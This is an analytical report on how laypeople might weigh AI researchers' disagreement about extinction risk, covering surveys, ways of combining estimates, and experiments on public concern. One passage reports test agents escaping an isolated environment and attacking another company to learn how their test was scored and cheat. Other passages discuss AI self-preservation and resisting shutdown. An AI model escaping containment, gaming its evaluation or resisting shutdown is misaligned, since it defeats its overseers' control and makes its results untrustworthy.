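Before deferring to the experts on AI risk, a layperson needs to know who they are. The people who build AI are the obvious candidates, but they know about only part of the problem. Researchers who study AI safety, professional forecasters, and social scientists who study how companies and governments behave each know about other parts.

Suppose extinction requires that someone builds a sufficiently powerful AI, that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend, and that nobody stops it. Engineers probably know most about how soon the AI could exist, and safety researchers have thought hardest about its goals. But whether anyone would stop it depends on things like whether a company would switch off its most profitable product and whether rival governments would cooperate, which an economist or a historian of nuclear weapons may know more about than an engineer. So when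 an engineer gives a single figure for the chance of extinction, part of that estimate falls outside their expertise.

Safety researchers have spent the most time on whether AI is dangerous, but many of them probably chose the work because they were already worried. Asking them is a bit like asking priests whether God exists. Priests know far more theology than most people, but their agreement is weak evidence because few atheists train for the priesthood. The people who build AI have the opposite problem, since anyone who thought the work was likely to kill everyone would have had a good reason to choose another career.

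The views of people who changed their minds after studying the question, as Krueger did, are more informative than the views of people who have held the same position from the start. Some people may also have studied the arguments for catastrophe, found them weak and gone back to other work, but they have less reason to write about it, so the public is less likely to hear of them.

Goldman's definition of an expert gives a layperson some help here. He distinguishes the main questions in a field from questions about the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. An expert in his strong sense knows many true answers to both. An expert in his weaker sense need only know the evidence and the debate. Many people are experts on AI risk in the weaker sense, including some who disagree completely about how large the risk is. They can reliably tell a layperson what the arguments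 are and which experiments bear on them. It is uncertain whether anyone is an expert in the strong sense, because that would require knowing how dangerous advanced AI is.

Sceptics may object that nobody has shown any skill at forecasting events like human extinction. Forecasters can build a track record only on events that happen often, such as elections and wars. Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, or even than chance, and that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases as everyone else. His argument is too sweeping for some fields, since astronomers can predict eclipses, but it is a serious worry about one-off events in the distant future.

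This objection applies to calm experts as much as to frightened ones. If experts have no skill at judging the danger, they are as likely to say "no danger" when AI is dangerous as when it is safe, and the man in the worked example should stay at 20% whatever they tell him. A sceptic who dismisses a frightened professor's estimate of 20% as guesswork can't then rely on another professor's estimate of 0.1%.

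Experts can also be useful even if they lack forecasting skill. A researcher may have no idea how likely extinction is but still know that a particular system tried to deceive its testers, or that a certain safety method works on today's models. Other researchers can check such claims, so a layperson has good reason to defer on them. When experts estimate the chance of extinction, the layperson should instead ask for their reasons and weigh them, as Lackey recommends.

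If he still can't decide, he is left suspending judgment, as Hardwig concludes for anyone whose experts disagree, and that shouldn't reassure him. A hiker whose companions disagree about whether a mushroom is poisonous leaves it alone rather than concluding that it's safe. Her decision is easy because she loses little by not eating it. Giving up advanced AI might mean giving up cures for diseases, so it's harder to say what someone who can't judge the danger should want done about it.

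## What AI experts disagree about

A layperson who wants to defer to experts about extinction can consult the surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research organisation, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the average was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

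The researchers' answers varied too much for the layperson to treat 10% as the expert view. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, with some answers as high as 100%. A layperson who asked one of them at random could easily have come away thinking that the danger was negligible, or that it was greater than the danger of playing Russian roulette.

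Even the way he combines the answers matters. Suppose three researchers tell him 1%, 10% and 25%. The ordinary average is 12%. Some forecasters prefer to multiply the odds together and take the cube root, which gives very low answers more influence:

(1/99 × 1/9 × 1/3)^(1/3) ≈ 0.072

Odds of 0.072 to 1 are a probability of 6.7%, just over half the ordinary average. Both methods are defensible, but he can't use either to determine which researcher is right.

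Researchers seem to have become more concerned since 2023, when the median was 5%, but the change may be smaller than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. In the 2024 survey, the share across three wordings was 51%. The pessimistic minority may have grown more. VentureBeat quoted the researchers who ran the 2023 survey as saying that one in ten participants gave at least a 25% chance. In 2024, 26% of participants did, though the questions may have differed.

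In 2023, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in leading conferences or journals to take a survey, and only about 10% replied. The rest may think differently. If 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, but only 30% of the others would have, the share among everyone invited would be 32%. The sample also probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less of their research.

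### Complaints about the questions

Several AI researchers objected to AI Impacts' 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came from a doomer's perspective. Some asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence, a machine that outperforms people at every task, will eventually exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. He complained that AI Impacts hadn't specified how AI would kill everyone, or what the AI would be capable of. Others were suspicious because AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement known for its concern about apocalyptic risks from AI.

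Dietterich's objection about assumptions applies to some of the questions but not to the famous one. A researcher might think there is a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence will ever exist, and a 20% chance that it would kill everyone if it did. She should answer 20% if the question assumes that it will exist, and 10% if the question makes no such assumption. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) quotes the famous question, which mentions only "future AI advances".

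Van Erven's complaint is harder to dismiss. Because AI Impacts didn't specify what would cause the disaster, researchers could include every possible cause in their predictions, but they could also answer without having thought of any. Dietterich doubted that most of them had analyzed the risks carefully, and AI Impacts didn't ask them to justify their predictions.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think extinction is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She said her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think, and that she had written about the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity. This is a good answer to the charge that AI Impacts wanted alarming results, but the wording could have influenced people regardless of intent.

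The sample may be biased in more than one direction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, where researchers might care more about other harms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

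### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 took part. They held widely varying views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

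| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
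| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

Experts who thought the risks were overstated were more likely to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that we can always turn them off. Field calls this view of AI a "controllable tool" perspective. Experts who expected AI to develop a drive to preserve itself were more likely to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls this an "uncontrollable agent" perspective.

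However, Field's figures imply that at least 20% of the experts thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks are generally overstated. These views are compatible, just as a fire inspector may think that people exaggerate the danger of fire and still check every building.

Field also asked how well the experts knew certain ideas from research on AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. An AI that runs a warehouse can't send out parcels if somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Only 21% of the experts knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (Field's summary mistakenly describes the 21% as everyone who had heard of it.)

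The experts who knew less about instrumental convergence were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field concludes that some of the scepticism may come from ignorance, and Krueger had suspected the same of his colleagues. But the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the concept could account for only about 5% of the variation in the experts' answers.

Worry could also lead to knowledge. People who are frightened of AI read about it, while those who find the first article silly usually stop there. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample through a fellowship in AI safety. There were only about ten of them, but ten very worried people who know all the terms could produce much of such a small correlation.

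A better test is whether experts become more worried when they read the arguments. Field gave each participant one of four texts at random. The texts included an extract by the AI researcher Stuart Russell about the difficulty of controlling AI, and a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change could have been due to chance. Only 87 people got beyond this stage, about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a real effect. A short extract also conveys much less than years of reading. Still, the experiment offers little support for the idea that unworried experts would become worried if someone explained the problem to them.

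### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers around the world in the summer of 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Just 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%).

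O'Donovan and colleagues argue that researchers resemble the public more than the debate suggests. They compared researchers' answers with a 2023 survey of the British public and found that both groups chose the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with only 57% of the public. Over a third of the public, but fewer than 1% of researchers, couldn't see AI having any positive impact on people's lives.

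A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found a similar gap in the United States. According to Portfolio, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. A member of the public who deferred to the average expert would therefore become much more hopeful about AI, though not necessarily less afraid of extinction. Another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues describe found that 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

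The finding that 3% put existential risk first doesn't necessarily conflict with AI Impacts' results from a few months later. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted related answers separately, such as alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and disempowerment (1%). Together with existential risk, these come to at most about 10%, nearly as many as named malicious use. The survey is good evidence that extinction isn't most researchers' main concern, but much weaker evidence that they think it unlikely.

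### Four disagreements that sound like one

Two experts arguing about AI on the radio could be disagreeing about how soon advanced AI will come, whether people can control it, how likely a catastrophe is, or whether present harms deserve attention first. Listeners may conclude only that one expert is worried and the other isn't.

Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 20% chance of advanced AI in the next 20 years, and a 50% chance that it causes a catastrophe if it arrives. Her colleague puts these chances at 90% and 11%. They will disagree about whether AI is overhyped, although both put the overall chance of catastrophe in that period at about 10%.

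### How soon advanced AI will come

AI researchers now expect high-level machine intelligence sooner than they used to. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, they gave it an even chance of arriving by 2061. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 one. But when asked in the 2024 survey when machines would be able to take over every occupation, they answered 2098. High-level machine intelligence, which would do every task better and more cheaply than people, could presumably do every job, so the two dates shouldn't be 56 years apart. That wording changes the answers so much is a reason to be cautious about the same researchers' estimates of extinction risk. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting a range, such as 2048 to 2103, instead of a single year.

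Experts also mean different things by advanced AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. Of these, 22% thought that AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, but 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is far less demanding than AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence. Experts could therefore agree about what today's systems can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. With only 103 people polled, each percentage could be off by up to ten points or so by chance.

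Apart from definitions, experts disagree about whether current methods can go much further. In an AAAI survey of 475 members that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. One of Field's respondents complained that people "extrapolate naively from a graph". These surveys predate the systems of 2026, and some doubters may have changed their minds since. According to Portfolio, the leaders of the big AI laboratories expect much faster progress than the median expert. They know more about their unreleased systems, but they also need to sell products and impress investors.

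An expert who thinks advanced AI is far away may be just as pessimistic about controlling it as one who thinks it is near. If she says on television that AGI is nowhere near, viewers may think she is calling it harmless.

### Whether people can control it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. The Czech SMARTmania article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat.

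Experts who see AI as an agent can point out that nobody told the agents to attack anyone, while those who see it as a tool can reply that the agents were still trying to do well on a test people had set them, and that the engineers should have isolated them better. The incident shows that a goal as ordinary as passing a test can lead to an attack, but it doesn't show whether better isolation would contain a more capable system.

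Some experts think time is short. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, said in an interview that superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it.

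Krueger described a slower way of losing control in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). As AI automates more of the economy and society, he said, "we are handing over more and more power to it". This could happen without any machine escaping. An expert who says we can always turn AI off may be right about a rogue program, but an off switch would be of little use if hospitals, banks and power stations couldn't run without AI.

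### How likely a catastrophe is

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 prompted other researchers to publicly state their own estimates. Palisade Research, a non-profit, also released interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The table combines some of these estimates with older ones and with Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's, from NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*

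| Expert | Estimate | What it refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher (2024) | 99% | Existential catastrophe | Field |
| Geoffrey Irving, has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind (2026) | About 50% | Human extinction | SMARTmania |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (2026) | More than 10% | Human extinction within ten years | L.A. Times |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind (2026) | At least 10% | Human extinction | SMARTmania |
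| Geoffrey Hinton (2026) | 10% | AI kills everyone, possibly within ten years | NDTV |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer (2023) | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe | Field |

The estimates differ by more than the table suggests, because a 10% chance within ten years is more alarming than a 10% chance with no time limit. The table also can't show how common each view is. Palisade admits that its interviewees are unrepresentative because it found them through its own contacts and too many of them work on safety. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her salary.

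The word "catastrophe" doesn't always mean extinction either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts. In such studies, experts usually see each other's answers and can revise their own. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that they put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5%. NDTV gives 10% for what appears to be the same study, so the exact estimate is uncertain. But the study counted losses of over $100 billion as catastrophic, so a cyberattack that ruined several banks without killing anyone could qualify. An expert might well accept the 21.5% and still agree with LeCun about extinction.

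Someone confused by these numbers might ask a chatbot. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and their answers put the risk at 10%. He warns that these answers are not independent judgments, because they probably reflect published polls of experts and the choices of the companies that trained the models. A chatbot's answer therefore adds little or nothing to what a layperson could read in the survey.

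### Whether present harms should come first

Some experts mainly object to how much attention extinction gets. Van Erven told Scientific American that vague talk about extinction is a "smokescreen" that hides more urgent problems. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers and researchers to focus on the risks that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones. Grace answered that the different concerns together give a reason to be careful about AI.

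Researchers in AI Impacts' newest survey were more concerned about familiar harms. When they considered the next 30 years, 83% thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Still, 46% is a large share, and many of those researchers must also have been concerned about false information.

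Experts who put present harms first may still accept that extinction is a danger, as may the people in Moss and Sleegers's study who said that other problems mattered more. Some experts who call extinction a distraction think it is very unlikely, but a listener can't tell this from the word alone and has to ask what probability they would give.

### Agreement and the question of pace

Experts who disagree about the danger often agree that somebody should study it. In AI Impacts' newest survey, 72% of researchers wanted more research on AI safety. In Field's survey, industry workers disagreed slightly more strongly than safety researchers with the idea that safety work wastes time, though both groups were tiny. Many pessimists also see some chance that AI will turn out very well. Grace and colleagues found that 59% of the researchers in the 2023 survey who expected more bad than good from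 advanced AI still gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

AI experts agree much less about how fast AI should advance. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. SMARTmania reports that Irving thought this was not enough. He thought AI companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate with each other, and that any of them could simply stop.

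Nearly 40% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll the following month wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of those in what is probably the same poll favoured slowing or stopping. This may mean opinion has shifted since 2024, but the poll was small and the question was different. A researcher who told AI Impacts that a slower pace would make him more optimistic might still oppose a slowdown if he thought only the most careful companies would take part.

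## What expert disagreement does to public concern

A layperson who hears AI experts contradict each other could react in at least three ways. He may decide that nobody knows whether AI is dangerous and that he can wait to worry until somebody does. He may decide that if some experts are afraid of AI, he should be too. Or he may believe whichever experts say what he wants to hear.

If expert disagreement creates doubt, people should become less sure of their opinions and less willing to support action, whether or not they have high hopes for AI. This effect should grow as the experts become more evenly divided. If people respond with precaution, they should worry as soon as they learn that a few serious researchers are frightened, and hearing from calm researchers as well should do little to reassure them. If selection is at work, people who want AI to turn out well will listen to the calm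 experts and people who already dislike it will listen to the frightened ones, so the two groups should move further apart while the average level of concern may hardly change.

Doubt and precaution can both be sensible. If two doctors disagree about whether you need an operation, and your illness is progressing slowly, you may as well wait for another scan. Waiting is less attractive with AI, because companies keep building it in the meantime. The case for precaution is that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. *Big bang, low bar* applies this principle to AI and criticizes a 2023 editorial in Nature, which urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Selection is harder to defend, though people who do it probably think they have found the better expert.

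The effect of disagreement also depends on perceived consensus, which is the share of experts a layperson believes agree on a question. This may be far from the real share. A newspaper article reporting that AI researchers disagree could alarm a reader who assumed they were all calm and relieve one who assumed they were all terrified.

### When half say 1% and half say 20%

Suppose half the experts put the chance of extinction at 1% and the other half at 20%. Real estimates are more spread out, but this is a crude version of the two clusters of opinion that Field found.

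The plain average is 10.5%. Forecasters who prefer to combine odds would take the geometric mean of 1 to 99 and 1 to 4:

√(1/99 × 1/4) ≈ 0.050

Odds of 0.050 to 1 are a probability of 4.8%. A person who believes only the comforting half of the experts gets 1%, and a very cautious person who believes only the frightened half gets 20%. The table shows how each answer changes with the share of frightened experts.

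| How the layperson decides | 10% of experts say 20% | 50% of experts say 20% | 90% of experts say 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the plain average | 2.9% | 10.5% | 18.1% |
| Takes the geometric mean of the odds | 1.4% | 4.8% | 15.4% |
| Believes the comforting experts | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Believes the frightened experts | 20% | 20% | 20% |

People who average the experts' estimates change their own as the experts do, but a person who believes the comforting experts stays at 1% even when nine out of ten are frightened, because he needs only one to reassure him. The table has no row for people who conclude that nobody knows, since they will either keep the estimate they started with or refuse to give one.

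The plain average is right if only one half of the experts understands the problem and the layperson has no idea which. The geometric mean has the advantage of giving the same answer whether the layperson combines the estimates before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose everybody learns of a test result that is four times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Multiplying the combined odds by four gives 16.7%, and so does multiplying each half's odds by four before combining them. With the plain average, the layperson gets 31.9% if he combines the estimates before hearing the result and 26.9% if he combines them afterwards.

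Wishful thinking can still influence how someone combines expert estimates. Someone who knows both methods and would rather not worry can choose the geometric mean, which cuts their estimate by more than half, and still truthfully say that they took every expert into account.

Selection can also mislead pollsters. If 70 out of 100 people believe the comforting experts and 30 believe the frightened ones, the average estimate is 6.7%. A newspaper that printed this figure would make the public seem moderate, though none of the 100 people held a moderate view.

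### How selection could connect wishful thinking with deference

So far this report has treated wishful thinking and deference as rival explanations for why people don't worry about advanced AI. They would work together if people chose to believe the experts who told them what they wanted to hear. Disagreement among experts makes the evidence more ambiguous, and ambiguity makes wishful thinking easier, as it did in the laboratory. A person who then chose a reassuring expert would appear to be deferring to expertise.

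Suppose a student has just borrowed a lot of money to study computer science and would hate to hear that AI is a menace. If every expert put the chance of extinction at 20%, he would have to decide that he knew better than all of them in order to stay calm. But half of them say 1%, so he can agree with a famous professor instead. When a pollster asks why he isn't worried, he truthfully answers that he listens to the experts.

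This chain is a hypothesis. No published experiment seems to have tested it on AI, although researchers have tested parts of it on other subjects.

We can test whether people are deferring to an expert or chose him because he was reassuring by watching how they react when he becomes worried. Those who were deferring will start to worry too, while those who chose him for reassurance will decide that his judgment has declined and look for another expert. When Yoshua Bengio went from calm to alarmed about AI, it would have been a good time to test this on people who used to cite him.

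However, people can favour a reassuring expert without wishing him to be right. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous. She meets an expert she knows nothing about, so she gives him a 50% chance of being competent. She assumes that competent experts are right 90% of the time and incompetent ones 50% of the time. If he tells her that AI is dangerous, she should lower the chance that he is competent to 26%. If he tells her that it's safe, she should raise it to 62%. She trusts the reassuring expert more than twice as much because he agrees with what she already believed, and she would do so whatever she hoped was true. If she had started at 90%, she would trust the expert more if he said AI was dangerous.

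To show that wishful thinking is at work, researchers would have to compare people who started with the same estimate of the risk and find that, after they learn that experts disagree, worry falls more among those who have more to gain from AI or dread it more. Finding that calm people tend to quote calm experts would not be enough to show this.

### Experiments on climate change and other subjects

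In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014), Aklin and Urpelainen report a survey experiment on Americans in which even modest disagreement among scientists reduced support for environmental policies. People may not want to pay for a remedy until scientists are sure they need one. It could also be that people who would rather not pay choose to believe the few scientists who dissent.

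But in that experiment the dissenters were the reassuring ones. Environmental scientists mostly warn of harm, so people who hear that some disagree learn that things may not be so bad. For many years the dissenters on AI were the ones who were afraid. Their dissent was bad news to someone who had assumed that AI was harmless, so hearing about it might not have the same calming effect.

In another experiment, reported in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, researchers randomly assigned people to read that 97% of climate scientists agreed about climate change, to read that 63% did, or gave them nothing to read. Two other groups read statements about high or low agreement on genetically modified food. People estimated the consensus before and after reading. When their estimates changed, their own beliefs tended to change too.

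However, the 63% message may be a weak test of the effect of dissent. Surveys in six European countries found that people's estimates of the scientific consensus on climate change ranged from 65% in the United Kingdom to 71% in Ireland, although the actual figure is at least 97%. A message that 63% of scientists agree would therefore be close to what these people already believed.

The largest study of this kind is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), which mentions those European surveys. The study recruited 10,527 people online. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Others also read that 88% of the experts surveyed called climate change a crisis. A control group read neither statement.

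| What Većkalov and colleagues measured | Effect of the 97% message, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about how far scientists agree | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10, depending on the belief | 0.01 to 0.15 across these beliefs |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |

If you picked at random one person who had read the message and one who hadn't, the one who had read it would estimate the consensus more accurately about 63% of the time, but would be more worried only about 51% of the time. The message did not directly increase support for public action, and adding that most experts see a crisis made no further difference.

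People therefore learned what the scientists thought without adopting much of their worry. If this carries over to AI, a survey of AI researchers reported on the evening news might greatly change what viewers think the researchers believe, but leave most viewers about as worried as before. The effect could be larger for AI, because the climate message worked better on people who hadn't come across it before, and far fewer people know what AI researchers think about extinction. Većkalov and colleagues used convenience samples in which 68% of participants had a university degree, so their results may not describe the general public in any country.

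One of their findings counts against selection. The messages were more effective for people on the political right and people with little trust in climate scientists, who have the most reason to resist them. These people had usually underestimated the consensus by more, so they had more room to revise their estimates. But the comparison measured what people thought scientists believed, and someone can accept that 97% of climate scientists agree and still think they are wrong. A 97% consensus also leaves very few dissenters to choose from, whereas on AI there would be hundreds.

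*Cultural cognition of scientific consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2011) provides the best-known evidence for selection. Americans read about the career of an invented scientist with impressive qualifications, along with an extract from his book, and said whether he was a trustworthy expert. His qualifications were always the same, but he called a risk serious in one version of the extract and played it down in the other. The topics were climate change, nuclear waste and the right to carry concealed guns. People with egalitarian values were much more likely to accept him as an expert on climate change if he said it was dangerous, while people with individualistic values were much more likely to do so if he said the evidence was unsettled.

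This is a kind of selection, but comfort may have little to do with it. Few people find it pleasant to believe that the planet is overheating, yet the egalitarians preferred the scientist who said so. They may have favoured the opinion that people like them usually hold, or, like the woman in the example, they may have distrusted an expert who said something they found implausible. It is also uncertain how far such values affect opinions about AI, since political positions on AI have been less settled than those on climate change.

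How people react to a dispute probably also depends on why they think experts disagree. Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, developed a questionnaire of 17 possible reasons and found that they fell into three groups. Scientists may disagree because some are incompetent or have used bad methods, because they have different interests and values, or because the subject is complicated and uncertain.

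Each explanation for the dispute over AI makes a different reaction more natural. Someone who thinks the subject is too complicated for anyone has reason to be unsure. Someone who thinks the experts are driven by their interests can dismiss either side, by saying that the frightened experts want attention or that the calm ones are protecting their employers. Someone who blames incompetence may ignore the whole profession.

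Dieckmann and Johnson found that how people explained expert disagreement seemed to depend most strongly on their attitudes and worldviews. Political ideology and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories mattered mainly because they affected how credible people found science. People may therefore explain the same dispute differently before they know what it is about, which would make it easier for them to choose which experts to believe. Dieckmann and Johnson did not measure whether these explanations changed how much danger people perceived.

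### Experiments on AI

The experiments on AI have tested warnings, messengers and a debate, but none seems to have varied how far the experts agree.

Some experts complain that warnings of extinction distract the public from the harm AI already does. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that only the topic would differ.

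The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. When people in the third experiment used a ten-point scale, the rise was only 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction was needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would probably have reached the usual significance threshold by chance.

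Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after the correction. In the third and largest experiment, those who had read about catastrophe rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants in that experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read.

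These results make it unlikely that the public has a fixed amount of worry about AI, where more fear of extinction leaves less for deepfakes. They don't show whether governments spend time and money on extinction risk that they would otherwise spend on present harms, which is also part of the complaint.

The experiments only partly test precaution. People became more worried after reading one-sided warnings, but precaution implies that they would stay worried after also hearing from calm experts, and no participant read both. Hoes and Gilardi also came to suspect that their original question about capability mixed up how likely an outcome was with how large its impact would be. A higher rating might therefore mean that readers thought a catastrophe would be worse rather than more likely.

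If people defer to experts, a message should have more effect when it comes from a scientist. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested this with 2,142 Americans, though the messages were about AI's effect on the environment, not extinction. A control group read no message. The other participants read either that AI saves energy or that it uses as much energy as whole countries do. Half of the messages came from a scientist and half from a journalist.

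The content of the message had a large effect on opinion, but it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered it. On a scale from −100 to 100, where higher numbers mean that AI is better for the environment, the control group averaged 8.5. The favourable message raised this average by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from a journalist. The unfavourable message lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points respectively.

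This result may be weaker evidence against deference than it appears, because the journalist in the experiment was reporting what scientists had found. Participants may have deferred to the same scientists in both versions. A fairer test would compare a scientist with someone who has no scientific backing, such as a neighbour or an actor.

After reading any of the messages in the experiment, people rated themselves as less well informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, by about 4 to 5 points out of 100. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people may not have realised before that AI could both use energy and save it. If one message can make people feel that they know less, open disagreement between experts might do so even more. The unfavourable message also made people about 10 points more negative about AI's effect on humanity in general, whereas the favourable one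 made no clear difference. If people react to experts in the same way, a calm researcher won't offset a frightened one. However, the two messages were not exact opposites, because the favourable one was about energy use in buildings and the unfavourable one was about AI as a whole.

The closest thing to an experiment in which people heard both sides of the argument about extinction was an event at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, of the university's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as the idea that language models may understand human values better than other kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares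 (2026) compared the answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

Respondents estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming companies go ahead largely unhindered. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose much more, from 50% to 70%, partly because respondents chose between seven ranges and the median could only jump from one range to the next. The table shows who changed their minds.

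| How much people already knew about the arguments | People | Gave a higher estimate afterwards | Gave a lower estimate afterwards | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

After hearing objections to the talk, 35% of people were more confident in their estimates and only 8% were less confident, which suggests that the objections didn't leave most people in doubt. Newcomers to the subject gained the most confidence. The ten self-described experts were the only group that didn't become more worried, but only two of them changed their answers.

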